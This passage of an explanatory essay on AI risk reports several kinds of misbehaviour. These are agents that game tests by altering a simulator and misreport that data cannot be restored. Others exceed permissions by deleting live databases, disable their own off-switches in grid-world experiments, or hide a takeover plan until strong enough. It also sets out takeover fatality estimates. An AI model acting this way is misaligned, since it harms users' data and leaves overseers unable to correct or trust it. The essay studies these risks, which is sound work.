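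The theorem makes the strong assumption that nobody ever changes the objective. Companies change their objectives all the time, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that doing so helps. If the town starts with one unit for the factory and nine in reserve, the owner can tell the AI to raise output until each has five, and then stop. In their model, such updates reliably improve people's lives if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. The AI also has to let people change its objective, which an AI trying to protect its goal might not do.

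An AI can wear something down over years, as the AI in this model does, only if it has a coherent motive. But an AI whose aim lasts only as long as one task can cause smaller side effects during that task, such as draining a reserve or deleting a file.

### How bad a side effect has to be

A robot that knocks over a vase has caused a side effect, but not a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose a scale for distinguishing minor harm from catastrophe. They compare the baseline value, which is how well things would go if nobody deployed the AI, with the orthogonal value, which is how well things would go if the world developed in a way unrelated to what people want. The baseline is usually much higher, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit what they want.

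Suppose the baseline for a region is worth 100 and the orthogonal value is 20. An AI that leaves the region at 98 has undone 2 of the 80 points between them, or 2.5%. An AI that leaves it at 40 has undone 60 points, or 75%.

The scale doesn't use the worst possible outcome, because only a malicious AI would aim for that. Marklund and colleagues compare a misaligned AI to people who cut down a rainforest. Cutting it down is catastrophic for the animals that live there, but less bad than if people had set out to torture them.

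### Industrial growth that makes Earth unlivable

The largest side effect discussed in this debate would come after AIs had taken control of the world. They might then build factories, power plants and computers so quickly that Earth became too hot, too polluted or too dark for people to live on. If machines already did all the work, the AIs would lose nothing they needed when people died, so the objection that destruction is self-defeating would not apply.

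In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that an AI could kill everyone out of indifference. For example, if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. He also argues, as he does with Benson-Tilsen, that plentiful energy in space wouldn't protect us, because the AI could take Earth's as well.

Some people point out that we haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that we keep cows partly because we can't yet turn their matter into something more useful to us. The number of horses fell dramatically after the car was invented, and many of those that remain are here because some people like horses. An AI that liked people might keep us for the same reason, but Soares thinks making an AI care about us even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

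#### What it would cost to spare people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied below the post that Soares should say how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that it would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, since it would have to grow more slowly to keep Earth livable. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

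A month's delay matters so little because an AI that spread through space could use resources for billions of years. As a rough check, suppose the resources it could reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years, as distant galaxies moved out of range. By waiting a month, it would then lose about one part in 120 billion of those resources, which is within Christiano's range.

The energy in living things wouldn't change this much. By Soares's own rough figure, an AI that already collected all the sunlight would gain only about ten days' worth of energy by burning every living thing.

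An AI might therefore spare people even if it cared about them very little. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that we spend far more than this on protecting the environment and respecting other people's gods, among other things. By the same reasoning, a very weak wish to see people dead could be enough to lead an AI to kill them.

Soares answered that the post was about an AI with no concern for people, and that whether an AI would have any was a separate question. He also warned that an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might prefer to replace us with a version it liked better. Christiano accepts that a wholly indifferent AI might kill us for resources, but he thinks we are less likely to die that way than in a conflict, either between AIs or during the takeover. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would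 be wholly indifferent, because most minds probably have messy preferences.

Christiano is right that the size of the gain matters, but his figures apply only to an AI that cares about the distant future. If the factory AI cared only about this year's output, a month's delay would lose it a twelfth of what it valued, rather than a billionth. However, such an AI would also have less reason to take over the world, because a takeover would take time and most of the benefits would come later.

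#### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die, on average across the possible outcomes. He puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

He gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care a little about people themselves, or they might expect a reward for keeping them alive, for example from aliens. He then gives a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be impatient or racing one another, or they might never get round to it, just as human organisations rarely act on extremely small priorities. The chance that a small motive would exist and be enough is therefore 0.85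 × 0.8 = 0.68.

Greenblatt also allows for stronger motives to protect people and for AIs that don't want to grow quickly. He then estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

The takeover itself could also be deadly. If industrial growth didn't cause extinction, Greenblatt would expect the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds an 8% chance that AIs would want to kill people, or change them so much that it amounted to the same thing, and that many would die as a result. In half of those cases, everyone dies. Including the risk from industrial growth, the total chance of extinction is 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people killed to about 50%.

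A reader agreed with the structure of this argument but put the chance that the AIs would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15%. Most of that probability came from possible dealings with aliens. The reader thought there was only about a 1% chance that training would make an AI value living humans in the right way, because a developer who managed that would probably have prevented the takeover too.

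If we use the reader's 10 to 15% instead of Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that a small motive to spare people exists and is enough falls from 68% to between 8 and 12%. Most takeovers would then probably end in extinction. It is easier to estimate how much an AI would give up by sparing people than how likely it is to want to, because we know something about energy and distances, while the motive depends on how people will train AIs that don't exist yet. Greenblatt's argument shows that even very slight concern could save many lives, but both his figure and the reader's are little more than guesses.

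### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky often uses chess to explain why it is hard to say what a more intelligent AI would do. If you could predict every move that a much stronger player would make, you could play those moves yourself and be just as strong. You therefore can't predict the moves, but you can still predict that you will lose. The Elo rating system even gives the odds. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score is

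1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

We can't foresee a strong chess player's moves because the player sees possibilities that we miss, but we know that the moves will tend to lead to a win. The weather is unpredictable in a different way, because nothing steers it towards a particular result. Nobody can predict how it will change from hour to hour over the next month or what it will be like at the end.

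We can make similar predictions about a capable AI if we know its objective. If the factory AI pursues output, we should expect high output and shortages of things it can use up without hurting its score. But these predictions are too broad for us to know whether the first shortage will be of river water, copper or something else.

The outcome of a chess game is also easier to predict than the outcome of a conflict with a future AI. Both chess players want to win, and their ratings come from many earlier games. Nobody knows what goals training will give a future AI, and there is no record of past contests between AI and humanity. The comparison supports the claim that we would probably lose to a much stronger AI whose goals conflicted with ours, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such an AI.

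The comparison also doesn't let anyone predict a specific side effect, such as a blackout. Suppose an AI could cause any of 1,000 different side effects, each with an independent 0.5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 99.3%, but a prediction that a particular one will happen has a 99.5% chance of being wrong. If ten of the 1,000 would be catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe is only about 4.9%.

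The numbers are invented, but they suggest a limit to the objection that a destructive AI would defeat its own goals. If a blackout would hurt the AI, the chance of a blackout should be lower than 0.5%, but the chance that the AI will damage something else hardly changes.

#### How a grid's own software could cause a blackout

A blackout could still happen in a way that the objection doesn't cover. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that writes the software for an energy grid. The AI is scored on the number of outages and on whether the software passes regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a set limit. The AI raises these limits so that shutdowns happen less often, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes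 the tests. As a result, the grid has fewer small outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic one.

In this example, a blackout isn't the AI's goal and would probably lower its score. But if the score covers only the next few months, the AI may accept a small risk of disaster to reduce outages now. Marklund and colleagues note that the utility could rule out this particular trick once someone noticed it. However, there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

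They also estimate how much information a safe objective would need. In their model, an AI learns how the world works and then finds the best way to achieve a fixed objective based on outcomes. To be safe, the objective must contain at least this much information about what people want:

(1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, on average, that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome. If p is small, the objective has to cover many alternatives, because the AI may be unable to reach the first safe outcome on the list. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. More exactly,

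D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

where v is the lowest value that counts as safe, and q is roughly the value people could expect if the AI pursued an objective unrelated to their wishes.

If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is tiny compared with the data companies use for training. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to describe one safe outcome for the grid software, and that the AI might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

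The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on how far an AI can generalise. The basic version assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In a second version, the AI can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. But a rule such as "keep the hospitals supplied" applies to a huge number of outcomes that may otherwise have little in common. The theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a fixed objective given to an extremely capable AI, but it doesn't show that every such objective would be disastrous.

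Marklund and colleagues also find that an AI with limited capabilities can make people better off under an imperfect objective, and that an AI acting at random is fairly safe. An AI that can't write acceptable software can do little harm to the grid. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, Marklund and colleagues suggest that people could keep correcting the objective while the AI works.

### Coding agents that finish the task and break something else

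AI coding agents already meet their stated objectives in ways that users don't expect. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a script that would add the contents of one file to another and renumber the lines. The user also wanted to run the script repeatedly without duplicating the content. The agent met this condition by emptying the original file after copying it. The merged file was correct, but the user had never asked the agent to change the original.

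Chen and colleagues built 150 tasks of this kind. For each one, an AI model made a small, innocent-looking change to an ordinary coding task and wrote a test for a particular kind of harm. Another agent then tried the changed task. If that agent didn't both complete the task and cause the harm, the first model could revise the task, up to a total of five attempts. This produced 1,046 tasks, and Chen and colleagues kept the 150 that other AI models rated highest for quality.

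The researchers then tested four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark. On average, these agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm in question. In the 58% they completed while causing harm, a user who checked only whether the task was done would have been satisfied.

These figures show that success at a task is weak evidence that nothing else went wrong. They don't measure how often coding agents cause harm in normal use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which an agent had already caused harm. The agent emptied the file to satisfy one line of a request, so this kind of harm doesn't require malice or a long-term plan.

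It isn't always obvious which changes count as harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies what the user has allowed the agent to do in each of its 201 tasks, such as which records it may edit and whether it may notify anyone. Any change beyond those limits counts as collateral damage. The same instruction can be safe in one situation and harmful in another, so designers can't find every problem by studying the wording of requests.

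### Penalties for side effects

Because nobody can list every side effect, some researchers have tried to make AIs avoid large changes in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes lowering an AI's reward when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach. Once the AI has broken a vase, for example, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. The paper doesn't claim that this is a complete solution.

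Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a more general method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the AI a set of extra goals, which it doesn't pursue. The AI loses reward when an action changes how well it could achieve them:

New reward = R(a) − λ × Penalty(a) / Scale

Penalty(a) = sum of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)| over all the extra goals

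where:

- R(a) is the AI's ordinary reward for action a
- Qᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve extra goal i after taking action a
- Qᵢ(nothing) is how well it could achieve that goal after doing nothing
- Scale is the sum of Qᵢ(nothing) over all the extra goals
- λ is how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose the factory AI's three extra goals are to light the town, pump water and make furniture. If it does nothing, its ability to achieve each goal is 10, so the scale is 30. If it drains the power reserve, its ability to light the town falls to 2, its ability to pump water stays at 10, and its ability to make furniture rises to 12. The penalty is 8 + 0 + 2 = 10. If λ is 0.67, the AI loses about 0.22, so it won't drain the reserve for a reward of 0.2. If λ is 0.3, it loses only 0.1, so it will.

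The AI loses reward for becoming better at making furniture. Turner and colleagues penalized such gains because an AI that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. The penalty therefore also discourages the AI from gathering power or resisting correction.

Researchers tested the method in five small grid worlds. An ordinary agent irreversibly pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of the method avoided the side effects in all five worlds, even though its extra goals were random, and as few as five such goals could be enough. Random goals work because one kind of damage often interferes with many goals, as spilled paint does with anything that needs a clean floor.

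Small changes to the method made it fail. A version that looked only one step ahead disabled its off-switch, because the shutdown would have come after that step. Another version compared the world with its starting state, so it stopped a pallet that was already moving and would have done no harm. A third version compared the world with what would have happened if the AI had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

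Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why such penalties are hard to use outside these small worlds. The methods treat doing nothing as safe, but a car that does nothing on a motorway will crash, and an AI that balances supply and demand on a power grid could cause a blackout by doing nothing.

The penalties may also discourage harmless or beneficial changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste it releases. It might choose a process that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. If it found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

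In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes a great deal. If an AI is penalized for side effects and can predict how its movements will alter the weather, it might lose so much reward by moving that it never moves. Designers could lower the penalty's weight, λ, until the AI does something useful, but the range of values that work can be very small, so the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous.

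Newer work hasn't solved these problems. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares each action with doing nothing at that step, as Turner and colleagues do, but counts only changes for the worse, which would let the AI do unexpected good. But when Turner and colleagues tried a version of their method that ignored gains, the AI disabled its off-switch. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing measures work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because the AI must observe the full state of its surroundings. For now, a company that put an AI in charge of a factory or a power grid couldn't rely on these penalties to prevent side effects that nobody had thought of.

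### Can evidence count against the argument?

Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the automation company Mechanize, complain that this unpredictability makes the case for AI doom unfalsifiable. If nobody can say what will go wrong, the absence of any particular harm doesn't count against the argument. Good behaviour may not count against it either, because an AI that planned to take over might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed.

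The usual reply is that a prediction can be clear about the result without saying how it will happen. If I predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner and the beginner wins, I was wrong, even though I never named a move. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands an exact account of how AI would defeat us. But a chess game ends within hours, and the players can play again the next day. A prediction that AI will one day take over has no deadline, so people who make it can always say that the AI isn't strong enough yet.

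The complaint is therefore a good objection to the claim that a well-behaved AI is secretly waiting for its chance, unless those who make the claim say what they expect to see first. It doesn't show that the claim is false. People who say that an AI would spare the grid because it needs the grid face a similar problem. Both sides expect good behaviour today, so we can't use it to tell which side is right about an AI that no longer needs us.

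The claims about side effects are much easier to test. If capable agents stopped causing harm that their users hadn't asked for, even on new tasks designed to elicit it, that would be evidence against the view that competence makes side effects worse. The results from Chen and colleagues point slightly that way. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task but caused the harm in 72% of cases, compared with 56% for the newer Claude Opus 5. The rate was 54% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 51% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Chen and colleagues had found these harms with weaker models, and stronger models may cause different ones that the tests don't cover.

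Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model suggests a better test. Researchers could give several generations of AI the same incomplete objective in a simulated factory, let each one optimise it for longer and longer, and measure the things the objective omits. It would support the model if those things kept getting worse after the early gains had run out. But if the AI left them in good condition even when using them up would have raised its score, the model would be a poor guide to how such AIs behave.

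## Errors and poor judgement that defeat the system's own goal

The objection that a destructive AI would defeat its own goals assumes that the AI would foresee the damage to those goals. But an AI may be able to cause a blackout long before it can reliably predict that its actions would cause one. Similarly, an AI could delete a database with one command, but it might need months of experience at the company to know whether anyone still needs the data.

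### How a misjudgement becomes a plan

Suppose the factory AI estimates how much each plan would help output and follows the one with the highest estimate. It knows from experience that its usual schedule is worth 10. It also considers 100 unusual ways to run its power equipment, each of which would damage the grid and leave the AI worse off by 50. Its estimates for these are right on average, but individual errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25.

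Each harmful plan has only a 0.8% chance of looking better to the AI than the usual schedule. But if the AI's errors are independent, there is a 56% chance that at least one harmful plan will look better, and the AI will follow the one that looks best.

This AI has a coherent motive and needs the grid as much as ever. It goes wrong because, when it searches through many plans, it tends to pick ones whose downsides it has underestimated. If its errors were half as large, the chance of a harmful choice would fall below one in 10,000. It would also be safer if it refused to try anything new without asking. So the objection is strong for an AI that forecasts well or acts cautiously, but weak for one that searches many plans and forecasts badly.

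### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Some AI errors are the same every time, while others change from one attempt to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked which kind to expect as models become more capable and take on harder tasks. They did the work in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. If models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, more capable ones might pursue it more effectively, whereas erratic failures should look more like industrial accidents.

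To tell these apart, the researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how widely its answers spread around their average. If error incoherence is 0, the model makes the same mistake every time. If it is 1, the average answer is right and all the error comes from variation between runs.

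Suppose an engineer repeatedly asks two AIs for a valve setting, and the correct setting is 1. The first AI's answers average 1.3, with a variance of 0.01. Its bias is 0.3, so its error is 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.10 and its error incoherence is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1. The second AI's answers average 1.1, with a variance of 0.09. Its error is also 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10, but its error incoherence is 0.09/0.10 = 0.9.

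The two AIs are equally inaccurate, but they need different remedies. The engineer could nearly fix the first by subtracting 0.3 from its answers. For the second, averaging several answers would help more. An average of nine would have a variance of 0.01, which would reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.02. The same averaging would barely help the first AI, whose error would still be about 0.09.

Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions. When they averaged the model's answers in groups of up to 32, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an AI that acts in the world. For example, a factory AI can't average nine decisions after it has already acted on one of them and tripped a circuit.

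### Longer reasoning and larger models

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all at or near the frontier in summer 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, tried to fix bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed.

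In every setting, error incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions could explain this by causing both long reasoning and inconsistent answers, so the researchers compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

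That comparison controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors. A model might reason longer because it is already confused. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The results on model size were less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

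Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

They suggest two reasons for the results. A language model isn't naturally an optimiser and has to be trained to act like one. Random variation also usually builds up over a long task unless something corrects it.

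The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because consistent errors build up too. Suppose each step pushes an AI off course by 0.01 in the same direction and adds random variation with a variance of 0.01. After 10 steps, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 0.1, so error incoherence is about 0.9. After 1,000 steps, the squared bias is 100 and the variance is 10, so error incoherence falls to about 0.1. In this example, longer tasks make the errors more consistent. Extending the trend from these experiments to tasks that take an AI months would therefore be risky.

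### What the measure leaves out

The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objected to the word "incoherence", which the researchers had originally used on its own. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is one that can't pursue a goal properly. But a model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would have an error incoherence of almost exactly 1, even though its errors were tiny, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would have an error incoherence of 0. The measure therefore doesn't show how capable a model is or how much harm its errors do.

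The post also called the results on size mixed at best. In another model family, Gemma 3, larger models made more consistent errors on four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest group. The small imitation optimisers missed their target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a different one. A deceptive AI could also behave well throughout the tests, so its few errors might look random.

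One of the researchers replied that the team agreed with some of this and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, later wrote that the team had revised its blog post to make clear that the measure is separate from how often a model fails. The paper and post now use the term "error incoherence".

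The reply also distinguished consistency between runs from consistency within a single run. Suppose an AI picks a different harmful goal each time it starts and then pursues that goal competently for a month. Its error incoherence would be high, but each run could still produce a well-planned attack. A commenter doubted that such an AI would be stable, because an AI that could forget its goal between runs might also lose track of it from one day to the next and accomplish little. That seems likely for an AI with poor memory, but less likely for one that keeps good notes.

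The same commenter argued that the results are still some evidence against the idea that training had produced an excellent planner with the wrong goal. Such a planner would know the best way to pursue its goal and would usually take it, so its failures should be consistent rather than scattered. This is a reasonable inference about the models in the study, but weak evidence about much more capable ones. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that the measure also combines failures that have different causes and would need different fixes.

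### Whether a messy agent is a harmless one

The idea behind the study came from a survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023 as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. This held among living things, organisations and AI models.

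He presents this as a pilot study. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood that question differently. People may also find clever animals incoherent because they can't work out what the animals are trying to do.

Even if the pattern is real, an inconsistent agent can still pursue instrumental goals. The US Congress ranked among the least coherent organisations in the survey, but if it could get almost anything it wanted, it would have reasons to gather money and protect its position. An agent whose goals change every month can use resources for each new goal. Instrumental convergence therefore requires some consistency, but much less than a paperclip maximiser has.

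A less coherent agent may also be more effective than a more coherent one. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An AI with a capability of 100 that uses 60% of it coherently would then have an effective capability of 60, while a successor with a capability of 1,000 that uses only 20% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 200.

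An inconsistent AI, like one with no coherent motive, is less likely to carry out a long, secret takeover, but it is also less likely to hold back out of prudence. It might recognize that it needs the power grid and still ignore this the next day.

### Agents that deleted the data they were working with

The coding agents in the previous section usually finished their task but broke something else. Other agents have destroyed the thing they were supposed to work on.

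In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. Replit responded to the incident by separating test databases from live ones.

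A newer model made a similar mistake a year later. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov describes the incident as a lesson in the damage unlimited permissions can cause.

In another case, an agent testing safeguards against deletion wiped the folder holding the developer's own files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. The reported cause was a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. If a script uses one name for both a test folder and a real one, a command meant to delete the test folder can delete the real one. An automatic safety system had switched the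 session to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the switch may have contributed.

An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy may delete it, even if the agent needs that database to keep running. Depending on something can make an AI more careful with it only if the AI recognises it.

An agent may also act too quickly for people to step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped the database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are folders that point to other folders. A program that doesn't check for them can delete files far from where it started.

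It is hard to say how common such accidents are. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker, but we can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents finished safely. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells data security products. Even a low rate matters if agents run enough risky commands. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious mistake on each risky command has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 such commands.

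All these losses were far short of a catastrophe. A company can restore a database if it keeps good backups, and can limit an agent's permissions. An error on a power grid could be much worse, because a burnt-out transformer has to be physically repaired or replaced. The harm would also depend on whether many copies of an AI made the same error at once. If 10,000 copies each made a random mistake on one day in 1,000, about ten would fail on a typical day. If the same rare event confused every copy in the same way, all 10,000 would fail together. Consistent errors are therefore more likely to add up to a large accident, though erratic ones may cause more small accidents.

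### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No AI has caused a catastrophe, so some researchers have used games to study how language models behave when the stakes are high. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all.

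On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose simultaneously. Each announced an intention and took an action, and the two didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. There was also a small chance that the game would replace a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player would know it was an accident.

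At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited strikes, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which would be an all-out attack on the other country. Full strategic war was much rarer:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat or worse | Games in which it reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
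| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages represent three instances of strategic war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and the game's accident rule raised it to the highest. In one case, it had ordered nuclear strikes it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. If a player stops just short of total war, even a small error can lead to one the player doesn't want.

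The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. The two-to-one ratio is certainly weak evidence about the real world, because it comes from three events and a rule that Payne wrote.

#### Was the escalation bad judgement?

The high rates of nuclear use are weaker evidence of poor judgement than they seem, because under the game's rules escalation often served the player's goal better than restraint did. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time and never won. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of games. A real leader would also have to consider millions of deaths and what would be left of the country, but a game's victory condition can leave most of that out.

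Other results do suggest poor judgement. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Nuclear actions made opponents back down only 25% of the time. The models also misread one another. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

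*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half concern whether to escalate a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the scenario was worded, then gave each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The difference from Payne's results is probably due largely to the format. The models answered single multiple-choice questions, with no rival escalating turn after turn and no deadline for winning. The two studies also tested different models, so they don't estimate the same rate.

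The models' answers often changed between runs. The answer was the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. For DeepSeek's model, 78% of the nuclear answers came from questions where it also gave non-nuclear answers.

Consistent models weren't always more restrained. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases. This illustrates why error incoherence can't measure danger, although Jensen and colleagues couldn't calculate it because they had no correct answers to compare against.

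#### What a game can show

Earlier studies also found escalation. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run imaginary countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China over Taiwan. The models and the experts made many of the same choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected what they chose.

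Newer studies show that whether AI models escalate depends heavily on the set-up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson put two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis and expected the AI players to go to war, as earlier studies had suggested. At first the players avoided war, so League and Dawson raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

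A game can therefore show that a model is capable of a particular mistake, and what makes the mistake more likely. If a model that seems peaceful turns aggressive as a deadline approaches, its developers should know that before anyone relies on it. But a game can't show how often the model would make the mistake in a real crisis, where the facts, the people and the consequences would be different. The model may also treat the exercise as fiction, or just play to win. Good behaviour in a game is also weak evidence that the model would behave well in a crisis. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that wargames can expose failures but can't by themselves establish that a model is safe to use.

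The models in these games had no control over real weapons. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026), Payne says that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such models to support human decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could make a crisis worse by speeding it up and flooding leaders with information. A model that gives inconsistent advice would add to that danger, because a leader who asked once might be advised to threaten a nuclear strike without learning that the same model would have advised restraint if asked again.

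## Harmful motives acquired in training that serve no larger plan

An AI can repeatedly do harm in much the same way without any plan. Some people lie out of habit even when the truth would serve them better. If training left an AI with a habit like that, its behaviour would be less random than a mistake, but it wouldn't be a means to any long-term goal. The AI would then have no reason to hold back when the harm interfered with such a goal.

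### How training could produce them

Developers first train a language model to predict text, including the words of doctors, swindlers and science fiction villains, so the model learns to imitate many kinds of character. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it normally writes as a helpful assistant. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

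This training rewards what a model does, regardless of why it does it. Suppose the factory AI scores well whenever it reports that every machine has passed inspection. It might write that report because the machines passed, because it wants to please the inspector, or because it has a habit of hiding faults. If the scoring system can't detect hidden faults, training may strengthen the habit, even though hiding faults doesn't increase output and could ruin the machines.

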